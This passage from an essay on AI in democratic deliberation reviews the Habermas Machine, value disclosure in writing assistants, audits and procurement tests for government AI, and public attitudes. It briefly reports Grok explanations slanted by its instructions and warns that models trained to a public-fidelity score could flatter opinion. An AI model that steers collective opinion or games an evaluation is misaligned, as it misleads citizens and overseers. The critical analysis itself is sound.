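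The same table can account for standing, or how much each group's interests count. If all the gains in voting go to foreign residents and all the losses in ties fall on citizens, a member who gives foreign residents a weight of s should look up s × w instead of w. The colleague with a w of 0.8 who counts foreign residents half as much as citizens would look up 0.4 and still choose seven years.

The range of w shown on the chart is also a framing choice. Five years is never the best option on a chart from 0 to 1, but it is best across three-quarters of a chart from 0 to 4. Readers could easily mistake the widest region for the most reasonable answer. The method also takes the analyst's forecasts as given, and it can help assess an option such as seven years only after somebody has thought of it.

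### Telling users what a model values

Another safeguard is to tell people about a model's values before they use it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested this on 149 people, about half in India and half in the United States. Each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, while GPT-4o suggested words. Some first saw a chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions on religion, trust, security and social life, taken from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The four groups differed in what they did before writing:

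- No chart: they answered the 15 questions themselves.
- Chart only: they saw the AI's answers.
- Questions, then chart: they answered the questions and then saw the AI's answers.
- Comparison: they answered the questions and then saw the AI's answers beside their own.

Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of each finished text that came from the AI. On average, it was 20% lower in the three groups that saw a chart than in the group that didn't. Of those three, only the group that saw the chart alone differed significantly, taking 24% of its text from the AI instead of 36%. The researchers had expected the comparison to work best, but it didn't.

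Even the chart-only result is less certain than it looks. The chart-only group answered the 15 questions after writing and the no-chart group answered them before, so the chart was not the only difference between them. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's two texts as the work of different people. If one person's texts tend to resemble each other, the uncertainty is larger than reported, and the difference might not pass the study's threshold.

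Users also learned little from the chart about the assistant they were using, since most of the assistant's suggestions were neutral on the values shown. Copying less doesn't mean being influenced less, as the experiments on biased writing assistants showed. A member of parliament would probably learn more from a specific disclosure beside a number, such as "this total counts foreign residents the same as citizens", than from a general chart of the model's values.

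### How the Habermas Machine works

When people deliberate together, an AI system can also write down what they agree on. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher, is the best-known attempt. One of the questions in its experiments was whether to lower the voting age to 16, which is a membership question. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion.
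2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election. People then rank the leading drafts themselves.
5. People criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and ranks revised versions. At the end, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

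*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, reports results from 5,734 participants. A round of deliberation takes about 15 minutes. Participants rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They also preferred the AI's statements overall, but by a modest margin, choosing them about 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

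*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the system, reports that groups ended up less divided than they began. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than that. The simulated election contributed most to people's approval, more than the drafting model did.

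Choosing how to count votes in that election is a value judgment. Suppose four people would rate one draft 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and would each rate another draft 6. The first draft has the higher total, and three of the four prefer it. The second is better for the least satisfied person. According to Tessler and colleagues, an earlier version of the system was tried with both rules, one that added up approval and one that considered only the strongest dissenter. On abortion or citizenship, choosing between those rules means deciding how much protection a lone objector deserves.

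### Does the mediator's wording shape the agreement?

The statement that most people will endorse may be a vague one. For example, a group divided over whether citizenship should require five or ten years of residence could endorse "People who have built a life here deserve a fair route to citizenship" without resolving that disagreement.

There is some evidence that AI pushes groups in this direction. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents joined groups as ordinary participants, not mediators. A small proportion of agents helped people agree faster without changing what they agreed on. Under other conditions, groups converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative wording. People resisted AI-written phrases least in those cases.

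An AI's wording can also favour one side. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports an audit of a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain users' posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. Their simulations suggest that such a bias can grow as messages pass between people. A parliament that used an AI mediator would need to publish the mediator's instructions, because one line in them could bias the discussion of a right.

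*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that when models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs, they represented the minority less well than everyone else, probably because its members were so few. So the extra weight that the Habermas Machine gave minorities in small groups may not carry over to a national consultation.

Critics also object to the goal of convergence. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the system to produce convergence and judged its success by the same standard. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design leaves people only to write and rate opinions, alone and in private. Participants also had little control over the agenda, since a language model generated the candidate questions from a few examples and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or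 offensive replies. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that people trusted the system partly because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective.

The finding that people liked the statements still stands, but endorsing a text is weak evidence that a group has settled its disagreement. A better test would be to give the same people a case afterwards, such as the nurse with seven years' residence, and see whether they agree on what their statement implies for her.

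### Support without a verdict

Enríquez and colleagues make the fullest recent case for AI that helps people deliberate but never reaches a conclusion for them. They want it to preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and supplement active citizenship rather than replace it. The AI would translate, summarise, moderate and ask questions. It would offer several options rather than one, because a single suggestion can anchor people's thinking. Its use would be voluntary.

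The most useful distinction Enríquez and colleagues draw is between discovering agreement and generating it. Software can discover agreement by searching thousands of comments for one that people on both sides already support, or generate it by writing a new statement and asking people to accept it. When software discovers agreement, a person has still written the wording, although somebody has to decide how to group participants and how much support counts as agreement. Enríquez and colleagues cite the Habermas Machine as a tool that identifies agreement, but by their own distinction it generates agreement.

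Some experiments support the general idea. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which she could accept, change or ignore. Her partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but their positions on policy didn't change. In an experiment by Enríquez, people became less extreme after a chatbot asked them to state the arguments for their own position and gave them no new information.

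Moderation isn't neutral, however. When Swiss campaigners petitioned for women's suffrage in 1929, they held a minority position, and a tool that nudged everyone towards the middle would have nudged them away from it. Enríquez and colleagues present their position as a proposal for designing AI and accept that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, thinks democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

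A discussion also needs people who disagree. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reflected on a policy, some with an AI's help, and then discussed it in groups of three. Nobody held an opposing view in 53% of the groups that discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting, and in 17% of those that discussed police use of live facial recognition. If discussion is to correct a slanted briefing, who takes part may matter as much as which software they use.

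*Habermolt* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Enríquez and colleagues. It notes that AI mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back. It therefore has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which saves effort by removing the part of the process where people might change their minds.

### Dossiers and audits

Other safeguards apply after the analysis, when someone wants to know how it shaped a decision. Caputo proposes three for US agencies. A Model and System Dossier would document each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and form part of the record that courts review. A "material-model-change trigger" would require an agency to follow a new public procedure when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. Under "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had audited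 its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise as such.

The trigger could catch the kind of unnoticed policy change that the asylum tools made possible. Suppose an agency uses a model to assess whether applicants have "sufficient ties", and an update raises refusals from 30% to 33%. To distinguish that change from chance, the agency would need about 1,900 decisions made with each version. It could also run old files through both versions and read the ones where the answers differ.

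Caputo argues that agencies could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. That matters because ordinary procedure is already slow. A recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air changed only one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

An audit works best on questions that have an agreed answer. It can establish how often a summary misstates an applicant's dates of residence, but not whether "sufficient ties" should include friendships. If a court deferred to an agency because its model had passed an accuracy audit, the court could also accept a value judgment that the audit hadn't tested. Test records also wouldn't show that the model had left seven years out of a particular briefing, so the agency would have to keep the prompts and drafts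 as well.

### Matching models to public reasoning

Frazier and Reddie would intervene earlier, when the government buys a model. Under their proposal for "public reasoning fidelity", panels of citizens chosen by lot would study hypothetical cases, hear the competing arguments and give their decisions and reasons. Models would then receive the same material. A model that reached the panel's answer for reasons the panel rejected would score lower than one that matched the panel on both answer and reasons. Agencies would favour high-scoring models but would not be bound by the scores, and each field, such as policing or defence, would have its own test.

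Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that the measure rewards resemblance to the public rather than good reasoning, so a model that reasoned its way to a better answer would score lower for it. If contracts depended on the score, companies would train for it and might produce models that flatter public opinion. Frazier and Reddie would keep the test cases secret to limit this, but companies could still train models to imitate the public in general.

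They worry that reasoning will become homogeneous if officials gradually adopt a model's reasoning while the government selects models that reason like the public. Officials and models would then both produce fewer unusual proposals. In technical fields, a panel may follow whichever expert presentation it finds most persuasive, so the score would partly measure agreement with the committee that prepared the material.

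Polarised questions, which for Frazier and Reddie include abortion and immigration, cause the most trouble. If 55% of a panel wanted a five-year rule and 45% a ten-year rule, the average would be 7.25 years, which nobody wanted. On such questions, Frazier and Reddie would drop the comparison with a typical citizen and test whether a model presents the competing positions fairly. That is sensible, but the comparison then doesn't work for many of the rights and membership questions that people most want to decide themselves. Somebody also has to decide which positions are serious enough to present.

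### Which decisions people would let AI take

These proposals assume that people want to keep deciding. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries what role they would give AI in public decisions.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Prefer that an AI helps them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Prefer that another person makes community decisions for them | 8.4% |
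| Prefer that an AI makes community decisions for them | 3.7% |
| Would let an AI represent their arguments | 26.6% |
| Would base new policy or rules on common ground found by AI | 13.5% |
| Say AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% |
| Say AI should never set a criminal sentence | 70.6% |
| Agree AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |

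Most respondents refused to let AI decide on rules and sentences, even though the question asked them to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. They evidently had a reason that didn't depend on AI making mistakes. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one such reason, that "we humans are the ones affected". The nurse could use the same reason to claim a vote on the citizenship bill.

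The sample can't establish what the world thinks. CIP recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 67% of them were under 35. CIP says the survey isn't a representative poll. It also sorts the answers into "democratic surrender" and "democratic empowerment", labels that clearly favor the second, and its report paraphrases most of the questions. Most respondents who rejected an AI deciding for them also rejected a human doing so, an objection that would apply equally to parliaments. Someone who wants AI only to explain the issues may still vote for whatever the explanation makes attractive.

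### Who sets the criteria for the safeguards?

Someone has to choose what an assembly discusses, what an audit measures and which weights a table covers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much of that power the public holds when organisations make decisions about AI. At the lowest level with any public role, the authority picks the question and interprets the answer as it likes. Higher up, the public's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it, and higher still, the decision is binding. At the top, a democratic system also decides when and how such processes take place. NICE's council would be near the bottom, because NICE chose the council's questions and could decline its advice.

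Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving citizens a choice over the values that AI models are trained on. After three months of briefing, a council of 100 Americans chosen by lot would select three "constitutions", the documents of values that companies use to train their models. Some federal contracts would require a model to follow one of the three. The candidates would come from AI companies, research organisations and petitions with 100,000 signatures, and experts in government and industry would compile the briefing materials. The citizens would make the final choice, but the organisations and experts who already shape these decisions would keep control of much of the option set and the framing.

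Letting the council write its own list wouldn't end the problem, since someone would still decide who was in the lottery and what the briefing covered. Ovadya and colleagues' top level doesn't end it either, because someone has to set up the first democratic system before it can govern itself. In both cases the judgment moves to an earlier step, as Coan and Surden would expect.

It matters where the judgment moves, though. A parliament could adopt a standing rule that every briefing must include an intermediate option and report results for a range of s. If members agreed on the rule before they knew which bills it would affect, they would have less chance to design it to win a particular vote, and anyone could see when a briefing broke it. The rule would still contain a judgment, because a range of s from 0 to 1 leaves out the member who thinks people without a vote should count for more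 than citizens because no one in the chamber has to answer to them.
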